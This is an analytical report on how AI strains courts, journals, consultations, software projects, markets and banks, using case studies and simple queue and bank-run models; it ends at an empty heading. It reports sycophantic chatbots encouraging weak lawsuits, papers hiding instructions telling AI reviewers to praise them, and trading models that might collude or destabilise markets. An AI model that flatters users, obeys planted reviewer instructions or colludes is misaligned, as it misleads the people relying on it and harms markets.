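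Missing credentials are weak evidence of fakery until most genuine files carry them. If 5% of real recordings have credentials and no fakes do, their absence barely lowers the chance that a recording is real. If 95% of real recordings had them, their absence would be a strong reason for suspicion. It would also cast suspicion on genuine recordings from people who have old phones or who removed the credentials to avoid being traced.

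Watermarks are hidden patterns that an AI developer builds into a picture or sound, and they can survive some copying and compression. They identify only the output of developers who use them, so a forger can avoid them by choosing a model that doesn't add them.

Visible labels have a similar weakness when many people leave them off. If 10 out of 100 advertisements use AI and 27% of those carry a disclaimer, an advertisement without a disclaimer still has about a 7.5% chance of using AI, down from 10%. Someone who takes a missing label as a sign that the footage is real is worse off than if labels didn't exist. Labels can also reduce belief in true material. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false ones, though by only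 about a third as much as labeling them "false".

Detection is the least reliable of the three. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers, found that people's average accuracy was about 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Software does better on the examples its developers trained it on. But *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024, and a standard score of how well they separate real from fake fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic analysts. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested couldn't identify AI-made media, even media they had generated themselves.

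Detectors can also increase the liar's dividend. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings as fake, the people in 50 of every 1,000 genuine recordings can cite a technical finding in their defence.

That leaves checking sources, as in the mayor's example, which is slower because journalists or investigators need time to trace a file to the person who made it. Forgers have started to target this step too. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. A reader who checked the source of a published story would have found a real news outlet. An editor could have caught the deception by asking for a video call with the reporter, though this check will become less reliable once video calls are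 easy to fake.

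## How machine-written submissions overload courts, journals and offices

An editor can ask one unknown reporter for a video call but can't do the same with a thousand. Courts, scientific journals, government consultations and software projects face the same limit because they accept submissions from almost anyone. For a long time this was manageable, since a lawsuit or a research paper took days or weeks to write and few people made the effort without a reason.

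AI removes most of the effort of writing a submission but much less of the effort of judging one. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of stories. Its editor blamed AI, and the magazine temporarily stopped taking submissions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of American federal courts, which can't simply refuse to hear cases.

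An institution that can't keep up with submissions may let people wait, and those with urgent claims then stop bringing them. It may check each submission less carefully. Outsiders can't see this, so they may keep trusting the institution after it has become less reliable, until a bad decision comes to light. Or the institution may stop accepting submissions, which shuts out people who did nothing wrong.

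### Why delays grow suddenly

Suppose an office can review 100 cases a day on average. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time a case spends in the office, including its own review, is

average time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals a day | Average days in the office | Average number of cases in the office |
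|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 95 cases a day, the work grows by less than a fifth, but everyone waits four times as long, including people who wrote their own submissions. At 105 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by five cases daily, so after 200 working days the office is about 1,000 cases behind.

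The model assumes that reviewers work at the same pace however long the queue gets and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that cases arrive steadily, although a conference gets most of its papers just before a deadline, and that all cases come from the same range of difficulty. A fake that a clerk can reject in a tenth of the usual time uses only a tenth of the usual capacity, but one that takes longer to disprove than a genuine case takes to approve does more damage than the number of submissions suggests.

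### Lawsuits without lawyers

For about two decades, roughly 11% of US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023, and nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers stayed about level.

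Courts count every case, so better detection can't explain the rise. It is harder to prove that AI caused it, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no comparison group. But the rise is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and is almost absent from areas like patent law. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The archive they used contains relatively few complaints from people without lawyers, so the true share may be higher.

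By the second quarter of 2025, the number of filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases had risen by 158% per court. Lawyers are also writing more, with 23% more entries per case.

Yet the cases don't take any longer to finish. This doesn't prove that the courts can safely handle more, because delays stay small until an office is near capacity. Judges may also be spending less time on each case, which wouldn't show up in how long cases take to finish. Congress sets the number of federal judges, so the courts can't hire more when filings rise.

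### What the new plaintiffs gain

A plaintiff named Zhong, who is suing with his son over the treatment of Asian American applicants, told Law360 Pulse that AI is "a game changer" for someone with no legal training who speaks English as a second language (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). He has had some early success.

Some evidence suggests that others benefit too. Shah and Levy counted about 390 settlements a quarter within 180 days of filing before AI, and more than 900 by mid-2025. The terms are unknown, but a plaintiff who settles usually gets something. The mix of outcomes has hardly changed. Judges dismissed about 60% of the quickly resolved cases before and 63% afterwards, so the new cases don't look much weaker than the old.

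Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, is less encouraging. He scored the wording of complaints for signs of AI drafting, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court's form, the share with strong signs rose by about 14 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. These complaints cited more law but did worse:

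| Complaints written freely since ChatGPT's release | Strong signs of AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| From people who hadn't filed before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The two studies are compatible. If 14% of complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. Many recent cases are still open, and weak cases tend to end first, so the gap may shrink.

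Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened access to drafting but not to remedies. One of his explanations is that a model writes fluent legal prose more easily than it builds a claim from the facts of someone's life. Another is that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may persuade people with weak claims to sue. Someone who pays the $405 filing fee on a chatbot's encouragement and loses is worse off. But he also points out that being heard is valuable in itself, and that more cases at a steady win rate produce more wins.

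The gains don't seem to go mainly to the poor. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who got the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, and Zhong himself is an engineering manager at Google. Other people bear some of the cost. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that one law firm found employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in a year, and companies have to respond even to hopeless lawsuits.

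### Citations of cases that don't exist

In 2023 a Manhattan judge fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built the main database of such cases. He counts court decisions rather than filings, and includes those where the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had invented. He also includes a few where the use of AI was only alleged.

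*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The quarterly figures fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models.

Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The total was 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and has since grown by 1,644. Only 1,390 of those added cases are in the counts for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Perhaps 90 of the other 254 are from late December, based on the five or six cases a day Charlotin was then finding. Most of the rest must be older decisions that were found later, and more cases from the most recent quarters will probably be found later too.

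eDiscovery Today argued that better detection couldn't explain the earlier rise, because a better search would also have found many cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is only partly convincing, because the database depends on judges noticing a fake and writing about it. If a judge wasn't looking for fakes in 2023, a later search would have no record to find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that judges don't mention every fake they spot, and that most state trial court decisions never reach the legal databases.

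Known cases of AI hallucinations in court filings are still rare. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 in the United States in the first half of 2026. Federal district courts receive about 300,000 civil lawsuits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, so even if every known case were federal, there would be about one for every 260 new lawsuits. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many.

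Few of these people seem to have meant to deceive anyone. About 60% of the American cases involve someone without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a judgment. Lawyers have less excuse. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk found false quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or distorted quotations in the filing.

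An invented citation is much easier to expose than a fabricated recording, because anyone can look for the judgment. It still takes up the other side's and the court's time, and New York judge Linda Kevins has warned that it may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. The damage is more direct when a court makes the mistake. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a lower judge's order that contained false, apparently AI-generated quotations from case law.

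Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports Charlotin's warning that the risks now go beyond invented material. The next errors may be harder to catch. For example, if a brief cites a real case for something the judge never said, checking that the case exists won't reveal the error.

### Papers and their reviewers

Reviewers at scientific conferences are also using AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest in AI, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, compared with about 11,600 a year earlier. *Nature*'s *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reported that Pangram, the company whose detector Shah and Levy used, had classified 21% of the conference's roughly 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, compared with only about 1% of the papers.

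The number of papers did grow, but AI research was expanding quickly anyway, so the figures don't show how many of the papers AI made possible. The finding about reviews fits the overload mechanism better. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) had estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that AI substantially wrote or changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four earlier conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, as one would expect if reviewers turn to AI when they run out of time.

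Using AI to polish a review's English is honest, and it helps researchers who write in a second language. But a reviewer who submits an AI-written review of a paper she hasn't read misleads the author into thinking she checked it. She also loses practice at judging papers, which is close to what Hartzog and Silbey fear for institutions generally. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers whose authors had exploited this habit by hiding instructions telling AI reviewers to praise the work.

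### Public consultations

Automated comments on proposed rules are older than chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, many in the names of real people without their consent. One college student who opposed the repeal submitted 7.7 million under software-generated names.

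Many of those comments repeated the same phrases, which helped investigators group them, but AI can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of those it received. The volunteers he tested did no better than guessing at telling them from human comments. He then told the agency and withdrew them.

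Nobody appears to keep a running count of such comments, as Charlotin does for courts, and a count could mislead if fakes became both more common and harder to spot. A comment is fraudulent if it uses a real person's name without permission or an invented name, whether or not AI wrote it. Campaign groups have long handed out form letters, and a tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her objection clearly is taking part as the law intends.

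American agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments, not count the comments as votes, so the side that submits the most doesn't automatically win. But someone has to find the few comments with new information among thousands that repeat the same points in different words.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data that a great deal of other software relies on. In 2019 its developers began paying rewards to people who reported security flaws. By 2025 they were getting so many false reports, written with AI and describing flaws that didn't exist, that they ended the rewards in January 2026.

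Stenberg, who created curl, has estimated that bad AI reports make up 30–70% of submissions, though he says the exact rate is hard to assess. The developers had to investigate every report, since wrongly dismissing one could leave a real security hole open, so detection matters less here than in the courts. In a blog post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he described the "serious mental toll" of the work.

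According to the Linux news site LWN, he had tried gentler measures first. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped a little, but bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

Stenberg thinks many of the offenders believed they had found something and were not trying to cheat. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says he also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. A ban on AI would have deprived curl of those fixes. Instead, the project kept accepting reports but stopped paying for them. Stenberg hoped this would remove some of the incentive, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

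### Whom each response keeps out

| Response | Whom it keeps out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A fee, such as the $405 to sue in federal court | People without money, unless they get a waiver | Lawsuits without lawyers nearly doubled anyway |
| Ending rewards, as curl did | Researchers who need the income | It removed a motive but left the channel open |
| Identity checks | Whistleblowers and others with good reason to stay anonymous | Without them, curl's bans didn't work |
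| A limit per person | Unusually productive people | It depends on knowing who each person is |
| Fines and other sanctions | Careless lawyers, and perhaps cautious people without one | Invented citations fell in 2026, but better models may be the reason |
| Automatic citation checks | Nobody | They catch invented cases but not distorted ones |

A fee works best against someone who sends thousands of submissions. At $1 a comment, the student in the net neutrality case would have owed $7.7 million. But the fee would also deter some people who have a single honest comment. A limit per person avoids that. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began allowing each lead researcher six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers had ever sent more than six in a year, so the rule barely restricts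 honest applicants.

Sanctions come too late to save the court any work, because someone has to find the fake citation first and a hearing may follow. Penalties also vary widely. In November 2025 a Colorado lawyer's invented citations led to a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs, while a man and woman without a lawyer in Washington State paid $100, and many others got only a warning. Treating lawyers more harshly seems fair, because they have the training to check a citation and a licence to lose. Heavy fines for people without lawyers could also deter those whom AI has helped to go to court.

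Checking citations with software is the most attractive remedy because it excludes no one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. One state's court rules now require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A court could run the same check on every brief as it arrives.

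AI could also help reviewers with harder judgements. In a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had an AI system point out vague or mistaken remarks in reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who got this feedback revised their reviews. People still made the decisions, so the system could improve a review without excluding anyone.

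Letting software reject submissions would save far more time. Suppose the office with a capacity of 100 receives 120 cases a day, 36 of them worthless. A filter that removes 90% of the worthless cases and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones leaves about 83. The backlog no longer grows without end, and the average time falls to 0.06 days. But the filter also rejects about four good cases a day that nobody reads.

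Those four may not be a random selection. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by people writing in a second language. Newer detectors are much better, and Shah and Levy's flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. But even a perfect detector would only identify who used AI, so it would still flag Zhong, who used it. A right of appeal to a person would protect the good cases, but if an appeal takes a minute to generate, most of the 37 rejected applicants may file one and overload the office again.

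## How automated trading and rumours can break markets and banks

Too many withdrawals can make a bank fail within a day, much faster than the weeks it takes an office to fall behind on applications. Payments and credit are infrastructure because employers need them to pay wages and shops need them to restock. They also depend on trust more directly than a water supply does. Water pumps keep running even if residents distrust the water company, but a bank can run out of money because its customers doubt that it can pay them.

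Financial markets have a similar weakness, because traders are reluctant to buy when they expect everyone else to sell. Automated trading can turn that reluctance into a crash within minutes.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The account below follows MarketWatch's long summary of that report, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

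Worries about Greek debt had made buyers scarce that day. The trouble started in E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy them had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of the shares it owned.

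The company used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Under the 9% rule, the program sells more when trading is heavy, as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a quiet minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts.

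High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. But they act as middlemen and avoid holding many contracts. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls by about 3% |
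| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The mutual fund company's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The exchange's software paused trading because a chain of automatic sell orders would have pushed the price too far. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set a new starting price.

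The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so while prices were recovering. The number of contracts for sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself. The pause seems to have stopped a cycle in which each sale prompted others, although buyers might have returned without it.

The fall had already spread to ordinary shares, because some traders were buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. Many firms' trading programs also had built-in pauses that stopped them when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and many firms withdrew from the market. Sell orders kept arriving, and some could be matched only with placeholder bids of a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

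Pausing made sense for each firm, but the firms' separate pauses made the market worse because they removed many of the usual buyers while others kept selling. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that the crash had no single culprit. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, which suggests that their programs hadn't malfunctioned. The data company Nanex disputed the official account and argued that the mutual fund company's program never placed orders that would trade immediately. A later study found that about half of the program's orders were of this type.

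### What AI could change

The program that sold the E-Minis followed a very simple rule, but regulators now worry about traders that use much more complicated models.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warns that firms using the same few models or datasets could take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. Using separate suppliers might not reduce this risk much, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If middlemen can hold 6,000 contracts, 20 funds selling 1,000 each would strain them by selling in the same minute but not by selling on different days.

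Faster reactions from AI probably matter less in markets where machines already trade. In 2010, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, and a large language model may need that long to write one answer. AI could do more to speed up decisions that now take people hours or days, such as whether to move a company's cash to another bank.

AI may also find strategies that its owners don't understand. In a 2024 survey cited by the Bank, about half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used. A model built to make a profit might learn that it earns more in a crisis and trade in ways that make one more likely. Models might also learn to collude without anyone intending it. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, raised collusion again in November, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

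AI could also make markets steadier. The Bank says that better risk management might mean fewer firms have to sell in a hurry, and that portfolios tailored to each client might make investors less alike.

These are still mostly forecasts. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in April that firms hadn't adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, though the risk could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By the end of June she was warning that trading agents might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November the committee extended its warning to agents that make payments (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

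Regulators may struggle to detect the problem in advance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations among the risks hardest to monitor, because data are scarce (Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025)). In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions, covering governance and the development and use of AI. These should reduce mistakes inside each firm, but firms that follow all 12 could still sell at the same time.

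#### An experiment with AI investors

In *Ex Machina*, four economists at the European Central Bank simulated a rush to withdraw money from a mutual fund. According to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, they compared two kinds of AI investor. The first kind used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible action and updates it based on the result. These agents tended to all stay or all leave, and they tended to leave when the fund's condition didn't justify it.

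Learning from experience can produce this kind of pessimism. Suppose leaving always earns 1, while staying earns 1.5 if the others stay and nothing if they leave. An agent that expects staying to earn 1.2 will stay. If the others then leave once and the agent averages its old estimate with the new result, its estimate drops to 0.6, so it leaves from then on. Unless it sometimes tries staying, it never finds out when staying becomes the better choice again.

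The second kind of agent used large language models to reason about what the other investors would do. These agents didn't rush to withdraw without cause, but they reached different conclusions from one another, and the fund faced partial withdrawals that were harder to predict. The choice of AI method can therefore matter as much as the state of the fund. But real investors would face different incentives, so the simulation can't show how likely such a rush is.

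### How a sound bank can fail

A bank is vulnerable to the same kind of rush because it promises customers their money on demand but lends most of it out for years. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983.

A bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans that borrowers will repay in full, so it can meet all its debts if depositors wait for the loans to be repaid. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, they fetch only half their value, and it can pay at most 20 + 40 = 60.

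| Total withdrawn | Loans the bank must sell | Loans left | Owed to those who wait | Share they recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| 30 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 86% |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 60 | 80 | None | 40 | Nothing |

A depositor has no reason to withdraw her money if she expects the others to leave theirs alone. But if she expects them to try to withdraw more than 60, she gets nothing by waiting, so her best choice is to try to withdraw before they do. If everyone runs and places in the queue are random, she has a 60% chance of being paid in full.

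Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A depositor may know the bank is sound and still run because she thinks others will. The incentive to run begins well before withdrawals reach 60, because once the bank has used its 20 of cash, each sale of loans leaves less for those who wait. A little interest on deposits left in the bank would offset only a small loss.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, the largest one-day run in history, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it the next day.

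Unlike the bank in the example, Silicon Valley Bank had made serious mistakes. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and the day before the run it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit. Many belonged to technology start-ups whose founders and investors knew each other, so a warning could reach a large share of depositors in a morning. They could then move their money by phone.

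Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, looked at when people posted about the bank. Posts using its stock-market symbol, which investors favour, jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, and posts using its ordinary name followed about two and a half hours later. This fits with worry spreading from investors to the public, though some depositors may have heard by email or telephone first.

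*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, compared American banks by how much people had discussed them on Twitter before the run. During the run, the most-discussed third lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock-market value than the others. Losses on bonds and the share of uninsured deposits didn't explain the gap. Heavily discussed banks also lost more uninsured deposits that quarter, and heavy discussion made weak balance sheets more dangerous.

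The study supports the idea that social media made the run worse, but it can't show how many withdrawals Twitter caused. People may have talked more about banks that were already fragile in ways the data didn't capture. Nothing in the study suggests that the posts were fake or written by AI, and much of the worry was justified.

### Bank rumours made with AI

In 2025 the British firms Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper tested whether invented rumours could start a bank run. They showed bank customers AI-generated samples, such as false news that customers' money wasn't safe and memes joking about the bank's security (Cyprus Mail, *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows*, 2025). Of 500 people, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely (Tech Monitor).

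The firms projected that 1,000 such advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money, about £3.3 million in total at an average balance of £8,267. They also estimated that every £10 spent on advertising could move up to £1 million.

People who say in a survey that they would withdraw their money may not do it. Moving an account takes more effort than answering a question, and gives the customer time to check the story. Participants were also asked to look at the material, whereas most people scroll past an advertisement. If one viewer in 20 paid attention and one in 20 of those moved their money, 1,000 views would produce two or three withdrawals, worth about £20,000. Those rates are invented, but they show how much the projection depends on assumptions that the survey didn't test.

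The average customer is also a poor target for a rumour. British deposit insurance covered £85,000 at the time, about ten times the average balance of £8,267, so most customers would have lost nothing if their bank had failed. Matching the run on Silicon Valley Bank would take more than four million withdrawals of that average size. A rumour aimed at a few thousand companies with large uninsured deposits would be more dangerous, and personalised AI messages might be well suited to spreading it.

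Confirmed bank runs started by AI-generated rumours are hard to find, but markets have had a minor scare. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, once local officials had denied the story.

### What stops a crash or a run

After the flash crash, American exchanges introduced a scheme that paused trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Pauses suit markets because traders can usually wait five minutes. A bank can also stop withdrawals, but if it stays shut for a week, its customers can't pay their staff or their rent.

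The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" for trading agents, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). But switching off one firm's agents could remove buyers when they are most needed, as firms' separate pauses did during the 2010 flash crash.

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the insurer guarantees all 100 in the example, a depositor who waits gets her money whatever the others do, so the insurer may never have to pay. Partial cover works only if the bank has enough cash to pay out the uninsured deposits. With 85 insured, depositors have reason to withdraw at most 15, which the bank's cash covers. If only 30 is insured, a run on the other 70 can still make the bank fail. Insured depositors, however, have little reason to care how their bank invests, so regulators have to watch it for them.

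A central bank can lend against the loans so that the bank doesn't have to sell them. The bank can then pay all 100 if the central bank lends the loans' full value of 80, but it still runs out at 60 if the central bank lends only what they would fetch in a hurried sale. The central bank has to judge within hours whether the loans are good, and it may lose public money if it is wrong. The bank also has to transfer the collateral quickly, and in 2023 Silicon Valley Bank couldn't get enough to the Federal Reserve in time.

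On 12 March the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including uninsured ones, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds. Both promises were credible because the government and the central bank clearly had the money.

Fast official communication is cheaper, and it worked against the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon because anyone nearby could see that there was no explosion. Few people can check a bank's accounts, so a statement alone that a bank is safe may do little to reassure them, or may alert people who hadn't heard the rumour. The statement works better alongside a guarantee, but only if people believe whoever makes the guarantee.

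### When people stopped using the water in Flint

A similar loop can affect infrastructure outside finance. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from a local river without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. Residents complained about the water, but officials told them for more than a year that it was safe. Outside researchers and a local doctor helped prove that it wasn't, and the city went back to its old source in October 2015.

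The pipes then needed a steady flow of treated water to flush out loose lead and rebuild their protective coating. But many residents were using as little tap water as they could, which slowed the repair. In May 2016 officials asked households to run their taps for several minutes a day for two weeks. The advice was sound, but residents had good reason to hesitate because it came from authorities who had been wrong about the same water.

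Flint's residents weren't racing each other to withdraw money like depositors in a bank run, and no guarantee could have undone their exposure to lead. The city had to repair its pipes while persuading people to use them. Residents probably found test results from researchers outside the government more convincing than another official assurance, because they had already seen such researchers contradict the officials and turn out to be right.

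## How societal harm is estimated, defined in law and reported

Harm from AI to a whole society is much harder to measure than the lead in Flint's water, which researchers could test for and compare with a legal limit. Lawmakers have had to write thresholds for this harm with little data. Most estimates come from records of past incidents, models of what a hypothetical disaster would cost, or surveys of experts.

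### What each method can show

MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers more than 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Such records are useful for common, easily noticed events, like invented court citations, but nearly useless for disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening within five years, or about 2.1% a year. Even if that chance never changed, it would take about 142 disaster-free years to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence.

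A scenario model assumes a disaster happens and adds up the damage, as Lloyd's did for an imagined blackout. It can show which assumptions affect the cost most, but the probability of the disaster has to come from another source, often expert estimates.

| Method | Rare disasters | Slow loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Almost no information until one happens | Usually miss it, because no single event marks the loss |
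| Scenario loss models | Estimate the cost but not the probability | Need a price for distrust, which is hard to set |
| Expert surveys | Give a probability, but it is hard to check | Can ask about it directly, but the answer depends heavily on the wording |

### The MIT expert study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others said and can then change their answers. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

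To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

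The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. Three of them are the most relevant to shared services and institutions:

| Level | Infrastructure damage | Democratic norms | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | A brief local disruption at most | Minor violations at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Up to a city-wide power cut | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | $10,000 to $1 million |
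| 3. Substantial | Several towns lose services, or hospitals can't function | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Several cities lose power, or a whole country loses the internet | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Continental or global collapse, such as several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | $100 billion or more |

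The other seven are physical harm, property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. Physical harm counts as a catastrophe when it causes more than a million deaths. Trust appears by name only under toxic content, where the top level includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust".

#### The probabilities

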